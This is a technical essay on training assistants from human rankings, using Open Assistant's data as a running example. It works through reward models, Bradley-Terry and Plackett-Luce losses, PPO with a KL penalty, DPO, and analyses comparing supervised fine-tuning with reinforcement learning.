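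The last layer of a language model produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers become the probabilities of the next token. To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a model that had been through SFT and replaced this layer with one that produces a single number, the score. Kilcher and colleagues did the same at Open Assistant.

The new layer outputs a number after every token of a reply, so developers have to choose which one to use as the reply's score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes rebuilding an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. The team used only the number at the special token that marks the end of the text, because by then the model has processed the whole reply. In one example that number was 0.65, while some earlier ones were as low as −7.04. Training never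 compares the earlier numbers with anything, so they don't work as scores for unfinished replies.

A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 3 pairs for three replies and 36 for nine. The reward model scores both replies in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference into a predicted chance that the higher-ranked reply wins. Training minimizes this loss, which Open Assistant took over from OpenAI:

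$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked replies in a pair.

Volunteers ranked the three replies to the question about dividing by zero in the order A, B, C. A model that scores all three equally gives each reply in a pair a 50% chance of ranking higher, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training moves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, the predicted chances become 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C, and the loss falls to 0.42. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.09.

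Only differences between scores matter, so Ouyang and colleagues could choose any zero point. They shifted the scores so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

They also tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose rankings were not in the training data. They split the contractors into five groups and trained each model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

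Open Assistant trained its *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* on the project's own rankings in English, Spanish, German and French, plus five outside datasets. These included a tenth of a preference dataset from Anthropic and half of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. It is unclear which of the project's assistants, if any, were trained with this reward model. If one was, and it outperformed an assistant trained only on top-ranked replies, the outside data might explain part of the difference.

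### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, memorizing the training pairs instead of learning something that carried over to new ones. In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so one pass can train on the same text eight times.

The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step. The reward model then processes each reply once and uses that score in all eight pairs that include the reply. This took much less computation and made the model considerably more accurate on held-out comparisons.

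Dividing by the number of pairs stops long rankings from dominating. Otherwise, a prompt with nine ranked replies would count twelve times as much as one with three.

### Why the scores can grow without limit

Merging the votes into one order always makes the top reply win every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum at finite scores. In the division example, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 gave a loss of 0.42. Doubling the scores lowers the loss to 0.25, and multiplying the original scores by ten lowers it to 0.0045.

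A Bradley-Terry model has a finite best fit exactly when, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Ford gave this condition in 1957, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). A single ranking of replies never meets the condition, because no reply has beaten the top one.

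A neural reward model has less freedom than this suggests, because conflicting comparisons on other prompts can limit its scores. But a large network can memorize many of its training pairs, so developers usually restrain it further. They can stop after one pass over the data or penalize large scores. Kilcher and colleagues describe an optional loss term that keeps the scores from drifting too far.

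With a penalty, the gap between the scores depends on the developers' settings and not on how close the volunteers' vote was. Suppose a prompt has two replies, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared scores. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best gap is 1.63, which means an 84% chance that the winner would win again. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the best gap is 3.36 and the chance is 97%.

### Treating a ranking as a series of choices

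The Plackett-Luce model handles a whole ranking at once. It assumes that an annotator picks the best of all $K$ replies, then the best of those that remain, and so on down to the last. At each step, the chance of picking a reply is proportional to the exponential of its score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

Here $y_k$ is the reply in place $k$ and $r_k$ is its score. With two replies, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the chance that A comes first is 51% and the chance that B then beats C is 62%, so the whole ranking has a probability of 32%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

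Multiplying the three pairwise chances gives only 28%. This treats the pairs as independent, so some probability goes to cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single ranking can contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots, says that splitting a ranking into pairs "keeps the data but discards the joint structure". Once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, but the pairwise loss still counts that result as a third piece of evidence.

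The two losses also treat middle-ranked replies differently. While the model still scores A, B and C equally, the pairwise loss raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged, because B's win over C and its defeat by A cancel out. Plackett-Luce also raises B's score slightly, because losing a choice among three replies, as most of them must, lowers it less than winning a choice between two raises it.

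Using whole rankings does not resolve disagreement between annotators. In the five-annotator example, the pairwise fit gave scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. A Plackett-Luce fit, which uses whole rankings, gives 0.80, 1.29 and 0, so B still ranks first, by a wider margin.

Developers still commonly use the pairwise loss. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, the documentation for a current training library, lists Bradley-Terry reward models as the only supported kind.

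### Training the assistant with PPO

For the reinforcement learning stage, Kilcher and colleagues ran PPO, starting from their SFT model, on questions that nobody had answered. They used trlx, an open-source library for this kind of training.

Like OpenAI, they subtracted a KL penalty at every token. For token $t_j$ the penalty is

$$\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})}{p_{\text{ref}}(t_j \mid t_{<j})}$$

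where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model (here the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the SFT model gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the assistant now gives it 0.6, the penalty is $\beta \ln 2$. If the assistant has made the token less likely than before, the penalty is negative and works as a small bonus. Averaged over the replies that the assistant writes, though, the total can never be negative.

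The score arrives only at the end of the reply, so PPO must estimate which tokens helped. A second network, the value function, predicts the total reward still to come from each point in the text. PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It makes several small updates from each batch of replies. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, clipping stops the training objective from rewarding further movement in the same direction.

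A PPO run can therefore involve four large models: the assistant, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. It is also sensitive to small details. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the same token's probability vary from one calculation to the next. PPO's comparison of old and new probabilities would then show differences even when the model had not changed, and the KL penalty would be unreliable.

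Many libraries now offer alternatives to PPO, but the penalty is still used. For example, the trainer for the RLOO algorithm described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* adds up the same log ratios over the whole reply and subtracts $\beta$ times the sum from the score.

Developers use the penalty because they can trust the reward model only on text similar to its training data. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a theoretical case with four possible replies in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developers collect. Some replies appear in few comparisons, so one of them can get a high score by luck. A cautious rule that marks down poorly tested replies avoids this, and its loss shrinks towards zero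 as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its SFT model as a practical version of the same caution.

The argument applies especially to Open Assistant, because its reward model learned from text written by volunteers and then had to score text written by a model. Kilcher and colleagues say they added the penalty to prevent instability and over-optimization, in which the assistant learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They give no value for $\beta$ in their paper and refer readers to the project's code for the training settings.

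### What an ideal optimizer would produce

PPO only approximates the solution to the problem that developers set it. The exact solution has a simple form. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The aim is to maximize the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard derivation. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

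$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to maximize then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the assistant $p$, and the KL divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the best assistant for that reward model and $\beta$.

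Suppose an SFT model can give only the three replies from the five-annotator example, and gives the least popular one, C, 60% of the time. With the pairwise scores and $\beta = 1$:

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Probability × exp(score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

B becomes the most common reply, but the assistant still gives C about a quarter of the time because the SFT model gave it so often. The average score rises from 0.56 to 1.04, and the KL penalty is 0.23. An assistant that always answered B would score 1.55 but have a penalty of 1.61. Its total of −0.06 would be worse than the 0.56 from leaving the SFT model unchanged.

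With a smaller $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal assistant gives B about 96% of the time, A about 4% and C almost never.

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. This matters when the reward model has learned from merged rankings, because those rankings determine the order of the scores better than their size. A team that weakens the penalty on large scores may optimize the assistant more aggressively without changing $\beta$, so it has to tune the penalty and $\beta$ together.

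Developers cannot calculate $p^*$ directly for a real assistant, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$ sequences of 100 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by sampling replies and improving the assistant a little at a time.

### Using a reward model without reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the assistant unchanged. The assistant writes $n$ replies to a question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the SFT model in the table writes four replies each time, the user sees B in 59% of cases, A in 28% and C in 13%.

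Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so their arbitrary size doesn't matter. B would win equally often whether its lead over A were 0.01 or 10. The drawback is that the assistant has to write $n$ candidates for every reply. Rafailov and colleagues found best-of-$n$ a strong baseline in their dialogue and summarization tests, but the gains levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples.

Expert iteration builds the improvement into the assistant's weights. Developers sample several replies to each prompt from the assistant, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the assistant on it with the ordinary SFT loss. They can then repeat the process with the improved assistant. This is very close to top-reply SFT, except that the assistant writes the candidate replies and the reward model selects the best one.

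Repeated rounds quickly narrow the range of replies. If fine-tuning reproduced the winners' frequencies exactly, the assistant in the example would give B 59% of the time after one round and 97% after two. The basic method doesn't keep the assistant close to the SFT model, so developers have to limit the number of rounds or add a KL penalty.

A reward model can also help choose which version of an SFT model to keep. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings of their replies kept improving. The researchers therefore chose the version to keep using the reward model's scores.

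### DPO: training on the rankings directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal assistant also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the reply. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$:

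$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The table above can serve as a check. B's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.42, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.75. The same calculation for A gives about 0.44. The difference, 0.31, equals the gap between their scores of 1.55 and 1.24. Each reply's change in probability therefore works as an implicit score, and developers can fit those scores to the preferences without a separate reward model or new samples from the assistant during training.

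Each update makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, and is weighted by how wrong the implicit scores are. At the start, the assistant is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the preferred reply's score later leads by 2, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it trails by 2, the weight rises to 0.88. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred replies and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model wrote nonsense on harder tasks, including a summary that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

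"Direct Preference Optimization" used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for most of its experiments. At that setting, the model predicts a 90% preference only when training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's by about $e^{22}$, or 3.6 billion. If each reply has 100 tokens, this requires an average change of only about 0.11 in each token's log-probability.

DPO still needs a reference model, ideally the SFT model that wrote the replies being compared. If no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred replies alone and use the result as the reference. Data like OASST1 have no such model because people wrote the replies. DPO on such data would begin with top-reply SFT and then train on the same replies again, paired with the lower-ranked ones.

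DPO also has the problem of the perfect record. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and it never reaches a minimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. In ordinary RLHF, developers can regularise the reward model first and apply the KL penalty afterwards, whereas DPO uses one loss for both. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar et al.) analyses potential pitfalls of both RLHF and DPO, and proposes an alternative objective that outperformed DPO on some illustrative examples.

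### DPO with more than two replies

DPO also works with whole rankings. If $s_k$ is the implicit score of the reply in place $k$, the Plackett-Luce version is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_k = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_k \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels again because it multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by the same amount. Unlike in the two-reply version, the assistant also learns where the middle replies belong.

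Other listwise losses, which use several ranked replies at once, change how replies are scored or how the ranking enters the loss. Developers can drop the reference model and score each reply by its average log-probability per token, which avoids penalizing long replies for having more tokens. They can then add the SFT loss on the top reply, so that the assistant imitates the best reply while learning to give the others lower probability. *LiPO* (2024) treats the task as learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that search engines use to order results.

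### Is the whole ranking better than its best and worst replies?

Many developers train on only one pair from each ranking, usually the best reply and the worst. Zhu and colleagues compared two losses that use the whole ranking, the Plackett-Luce loss and the loss over all pairs. They proved that both recover the right scores with enough data if annotators behave as the Plackett-Luce model assumes and scores are linear in fixed features. With large samples, the Plackett-Luce estimates are more precise.

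The table shows how many extra rankings each simpler method needs to match the precision of a Plackett-Luce fit. The numbers come from the same kind of calculation, applied to a simple case where each reply has its own score and all the replies are almost equally good.

| Replies per ranking | All pairs | Best against worst only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% more | 4% more |
| 4 | 6% more | 14% more |
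| 9 | 14% more | 67% more |

With three replies, the two simpler methods do equally well, because the middle reply's win and loss cancel when the scores are nearly equal. With nine, using only the best and worst replies wastes much of the annotators' work, but it saves computation because the model processes two replies per prompt instead of nine. A team with many rankings but limited computing power might reasonably accept that waste.

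Best-against-worst pairs also exaggerate the differences between replies, because developers pick the most extreme pair from each ranking. Under the same assumptions, a Bradley-Terry fit to these pairs makes the gaps 1.5 times too large with three replies and 2.7 times too large with nine. The precision figures in the table assume that this has been corrected. Without the correction, the exaggeration has the same effect on the ideal assistant as a smaller $\beta$.

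These are best-case figures for Plackett-Luce because they assume that people rank the way it describes. People may not choose carefully from top to bottom, especially in a long list. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends asking people to compare no more than seven options, but some of OpenAI's contractors ranked nine. An advantage in precision also doesn't show how much better the finished assistant will be.

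Whole rankings have a clearer advantage when annotators want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that working out the mix of preferences in a varied population requires rankings of at least three replies, not just pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of all annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50-50, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. The full rankings differ, because the two groups always put B in the middle, while random ranking would put B first a third of the time.

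Open Assistant's dataset has little of this advantage because it contains only the merged rankings. And when a message has only two replies, the Plackett-Luce, all-pairs and best-against-worst losses are the same.

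## What does copying the best reply learn, and why might reinforcement learning add to it?

Top-reply SFT uses rankings only to choose the training data. Dropping the lower-ranked replies from a conversation tree also drops everything volunteers wrote beneath them. The method needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Researchers used it to make Guanaco, a well-known assistant based on Open Assistant's data.

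Picking the best reply to each prompt is enough to give the model better examples to copy. If two volunteers answer each prompt and the rankers always pick the better answer, the winners will beat two-thirds of all volunteers' replies on average, whereas replies chosen at random would beat half. With three replies per prompt the figure is three-quarters, and with nine it is 90%. Real rankers make mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. A model that copied the winners perfectly would match their standard, but the loss doesn't reward it for writing anything better.

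For a single prompt, the loss reaches zero only when the model gives the chosen reply a probability of 1. A model trained to that point would give that reply word for word every time, even if a paraphrase would be equally good. In practice, one set of parameters has to fit thousands of prompts and developers stop training early, so the model mostly learns what the chosen replies have in common.

### What the losing replies add

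A language model converts raw numbers called logits into probabilities. As a simplification, suppose each whole reply has one logit, and the model gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A small SFT step on A changes the three logits in the proportions +0.8, −0.2 and −0.6. It lowers C's logit more than B's only because the model was more likely to give C, so the step would be the same if C were an excellent answer. A DPO step on the pair "A beats C" changes the logits in the proportions +1, 0 and −1. It lowers C's logit because people ranked C below A.

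Real replies also share words. If one volunteer writes "6 divided by 0 is undefined" and another writes "6 divided by 0 is 0", SFT on the first reply trains mostly on the opening they share. DPO subtracts one reply's log-probability from the other's, so the opening's contribution cancels and training concentrates on the final word.

Lowering the probability of bad replies can also damage the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple method whose objective adds the log-probabilities of good replies and subtracts those of bad ones. The gain from making good replies more likely is limited, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, but the gain from making bad replies less likely has no limit. Each time a bad reply becomes a hundred times less likely, the objective improves by another 4.6, and the model can keep gaining until its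 output degenerates. When the model writes its own training examples, a reply that has become rare stops appearing, so training stops lowering its probability. In a fixed dataset such as OASST1, the same losing reply appears on every pass, so training keeps lowering its probability however rare it has become.

DPO reduces the pressure by giving less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that its loss can still fall while the preferred reply becomes less likely. Suppose A is preferred to C, and training changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05. A goes from a third as likely as C to twice as likely, so the DPO loss for that pair falls, even though the model gives A half as often as before.

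SFT avoids both problems by leaving out the bad replies, which makes it stable but discards the information in them. Le Roux and colleagues keep some of that information by giving good replies the full SFT update and shrinking the weight of each bad reply as the model becomes less likely to write it. They tested this on school mathematics problems with Meta's Llama 3 8B. As the model moved away from the source of its training data, the simple method's accuracy fell and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than either, and their own method outperformed DPO.

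### Copying selected replies as a weak form of reinforcement learning

SFT on selected replies maximizes only a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from older work on robot control and policy optimization.

Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that the source of the data, here the volunteers, writes reply $y$, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes it. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the reply is good enough to select and 0 if it is not. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the model's average reward, $J$, which can be rewritten as an average over the volunteers' replies:

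$$J = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)$$

For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \ln u$. Applying this to $u = p(y)/\mu(y)$ gives

$$J \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\big[1 + \ln p(y) - \ln \mu(y)\big] \;=\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}\big[\ln p(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

where $c$ is the share of replies that pass the selection. Only $\ln p(y)$ depends on the model, and its average over the selected replies is the SFT loss with the sign reversed. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a floor under the average reward.

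The lower bound equals the true value only at $u = 1$, where the model is exactly as likely as the volunteers to write a reply. At $u = 2$ the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.69, and at $u = 10$ it is only 3.30. So the bound loosens as the model moves away from how the volunteers write, even if it moves towards better replies.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers, but the example also applies to two ways of answering a question. Raters always accept replies that use the first way and accept half of those that use the second. The original data contains equal numbers of each, so two-thirds of the accepted replies use the first way.

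| Model's chance of using the better way | True average reward | SFT's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | minus infinity |

The bound is highest when the model answers the first way 67% of the time, so SFT stops there, with an average reward of 0.83. Reinforcement learning would continue to 100%. SFT stops short because many of the accepted replies use the second way, and it doesn't train on the equal number of such replies that raters rejected.

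The derivation only roughly fits Open Assistant. A pretrained language model doesn't start out writing like the volunteers, so the bound is loose from the beginning. When the source of the data is unknown, Qin and Springenberg propose training on all the data first and then on the selected part. The top-ranked reply also isn't guaranteed a reward of 1, since it can be merely the least bad one.

Their framework also lets SFT use more of the ranking. Developers can set several quality thresholds and include a reply in the training data once for each threshold it passes. With three ranked replies, the best could appear twice, the middle one once and the worst not at all. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to complete a series of tasks, weighting the data by quality this way raised the score from 45.6 to 58.2.

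### Reweighted SFT

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each selected reply's loss by $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. A reply therefore counts for more as the model becomes more likely than the source to write it. In the two-way example, this effect compounds until the model uses the better way of answering 100% of the time. Very large weights would make training unstable, so the researchers limit them.

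They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using 1,000 carefully selected examples of worked reasoning. They compared the result with a model that another team had trained by ordinary SFT. The figures are percentages of correct answers on two mathematics tests and one science test.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
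| Ordinary SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Reweighted SFT | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The largest gain, ten percentage points on AIME 2024, amounts to only three questions, because the test has 30. The language tests all measured reasoning on questions with definite answers, so they are weak evidence about open-ended replies of the kind that Open Assistant's volunteers ranked. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later tested the method more widely, including on truthfulness and following instructions, and found that its own variant of SFT performed better.

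The weights also require knowing $\mu$, and developers rarely do. Nobody knows how likely Open Assistant's volunteers were to write any given reply. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the probabilities of the Google model that wrote the reasoning examples, so they substituted those of the model they were training. A wrong substitute can reverse the result. Suppose the source uses the worse way of answering 80% of the time, so that two-thirds of the accepted replies use it. With the true $\mu$, unlimited reweighting still trains the model to use the better way. But if developers assume that the source used both ways equally often, it trains the model to use the worse way every time.

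*GFT* (2026) shows that SFT takes the same training step as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration word for word and 0 for anything else, with each success weighted by $1/p(y)$. A correct paraphrase therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as nonsense. The weight is very large for text to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a volunteer's unusual turn of phrase.

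*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduces dynamic fine-tuning, which cancels this weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that this improved results in mathematics but worsened them in medicine. They attribute the harm to drift, in which the model trains increasingly on examples to which it already assigns high probability and moves further from its starting point. They fixed this by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model near that starting point. The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with a different 7-billion-parameter model for each subject.

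| | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning with KL penalty | 42.0% | 28.8% |

None of these improvements required lower-ranked replies. So when preference training beats ordinary SFT, part of its lead may come from weaknesses in the SFT loss that developers could fix without rankings.

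### Covering what people write, or concentrating on what scores well

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. SFT minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which is large when people often write something that the model almost never writes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$, where the target is the ideal assistant for the given reward model. The reverse KL is large when the model often writes something that has low probability under the target.

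Suppose volunteers' best replies are brief 49.5% of the time, detailed 49.5% of the time, and an awkward mixture of the two 1% of the time. A model with limited capacity can learn one of two compromises. The first covers both styles but often mixes them, giving 35% brief replies, 35% detailed and 30% mixed. The second keeps mostly to one style, giving 98% brief replies, 1% detailed and 1% mixed. SFT minimizes forward KL, which is 0.31 for the first and 1.59 for the second, so it leads to the first. Reinforcement learning with the same target proportions minimizes reverse KL, which is 0.78 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so it leads to the second.

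Open Assistant's best replies came from thousands of people with different habits, so a small model trained by SFT may well average over them in this way. A sufficiently flexible model could match its target exactly, making both divergences zero. The two methods would still produce different assistants, because SFT's target is the mix of replies that people wrote, while reinforcement learning's target is the reference model's mix shifted towards high scores.

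### A theorem that seems to make reinforcement learning redundant

A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from their comparisons, and scoring new replies sampled from the assistant adds no human judgement. It is therefore puzzling that RLHF ever beats direct training on the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025; final version published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove a theorem implying that RLHF should have no advantage, then try to explain why it sometimes does in practice.

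Any assistant $\pi$ can serve as a reward model if its log-probability for a reply, $\ln \pi(y)$, counts as the score. The theorem assumes that the reward models under consideration are exactly the ones that arise in this way, so that reward models and assistants are equally expressive. One team fits an assistant directly to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and gets $\hat\pi$. Another team fits a reward model. It minimizes the same loss over the same set of functions, so it gets the score $\ln \hat\pi(y)$. The second team then uses reinforcement learning to find the assistant $p$ with the highest average score plus entropy, a bonus for varied output:

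$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\ln \hat\pi(y)\big] + H(p) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

The right-hand side is greatest when $p = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning takes more steps to produce the same assistant that the first team already had. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, in which case RLHF and DPO produce the same assistant. Their version also assumes that the set of possible assistants includes the ideal ones.

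"Likelihood" here means the likelihood of people's choices between replies. Both of the theorem's routes therefore train on the losing replies as well as the winners, so the theorem doesn't equate RLHF with top-reply SFT. With the pairwise scores from the five-annotator example, both routes would produce an assistant that answers B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%, whereas top-reply SFT on the ranked-pairs winner would train the assistant to answer A every time.

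The 2025 version of the paper has a separate result about SFT. Some methods create comparisons without any ranking by treating a person's reply as the winner and the model's own reply to the same prompt as the loser. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of this has the same average training step as SFT. Lowering the probability of whatever the model writes, good or bad, cancels out on average, so losing replies are useful only if somebody has judged them.

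### Testing why practice departs from the theorem

Swamy and colleagues used OpenAI's data on summarizing Reddit posts and two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained each model by SFT on people's summaries, then continued with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the rival method, online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The assistant then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both methods used the same loss with the same settings and differed only in their training pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people.

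| Win rate against people's summaries | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Using a reward model added about six points when both methods started from SFT, although the theorem predicts no difference. Moving from SFT to DPO added about 24 points, but this gain does not isolate what rankings add to imitation, because DPO also used new data. Isolating it would require a missing baseline, SFT on the winning summary from each pair, which is what top-reply SFT would do.

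Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online DPO. One is that extra samples make it easier to find a good assistant, but nearly tripling the number of posts for which the assistant wrote summaries raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. Another is that reward models make better use of varied data. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with a narrower set, pairs from the SFT model judged by GPT-4o, online DPO still improved on DPO, from 56.8% to 65.2%. A third is that DPO is worse at keeping the model close to the reference model. They accept that this contributes, but note that both methods used the same penalty and that DPO still fell short in earlier studies where other teams added a stricter one.

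They did find that separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better. The smaller reward model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the scores implicit in DPO. Both started from the same model and learned from the same data, so the difference needed an explanation.

The explanation they favour is that judging is easier to learn than writing. To recognize that "6 divided by 0 is 0" is a bad reply, a model only has to notice one false statement. To write a good reply, it has to choose a suitable word at every step. A large network can represent either skill, but it tends to need fewer examples to learn the simpler one. The first stage of RLHF can therefore learn a simple rule for judging from limited human data. The second stage searches for the assistant that does best under that rule, which takes computation but no more human judgement. DPO has to learn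 the more complicated skill directly from the comparisons.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. They first cut the summaries to two words, which left hardly any writing to do. Online DPO scored 23.2% and DPO scored 21.9%. They then graded full summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a hidden human summary. A model can only judge that well if it knows the hidden summary, and then it could also write it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and DPO scored 0.354.

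The predictions held, but both tests also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and overlap with a hidden text is hard to predict from the post, so a reward model may have had little to learn. More direct evidence comes from best-of-$n$ sampling, where a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter assistant about as well as one as large as the assistant. Larger assistants wrote better summaries, which suggests that the extra capacity was needed for writing but not for judging.

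### Replies and rival explanations

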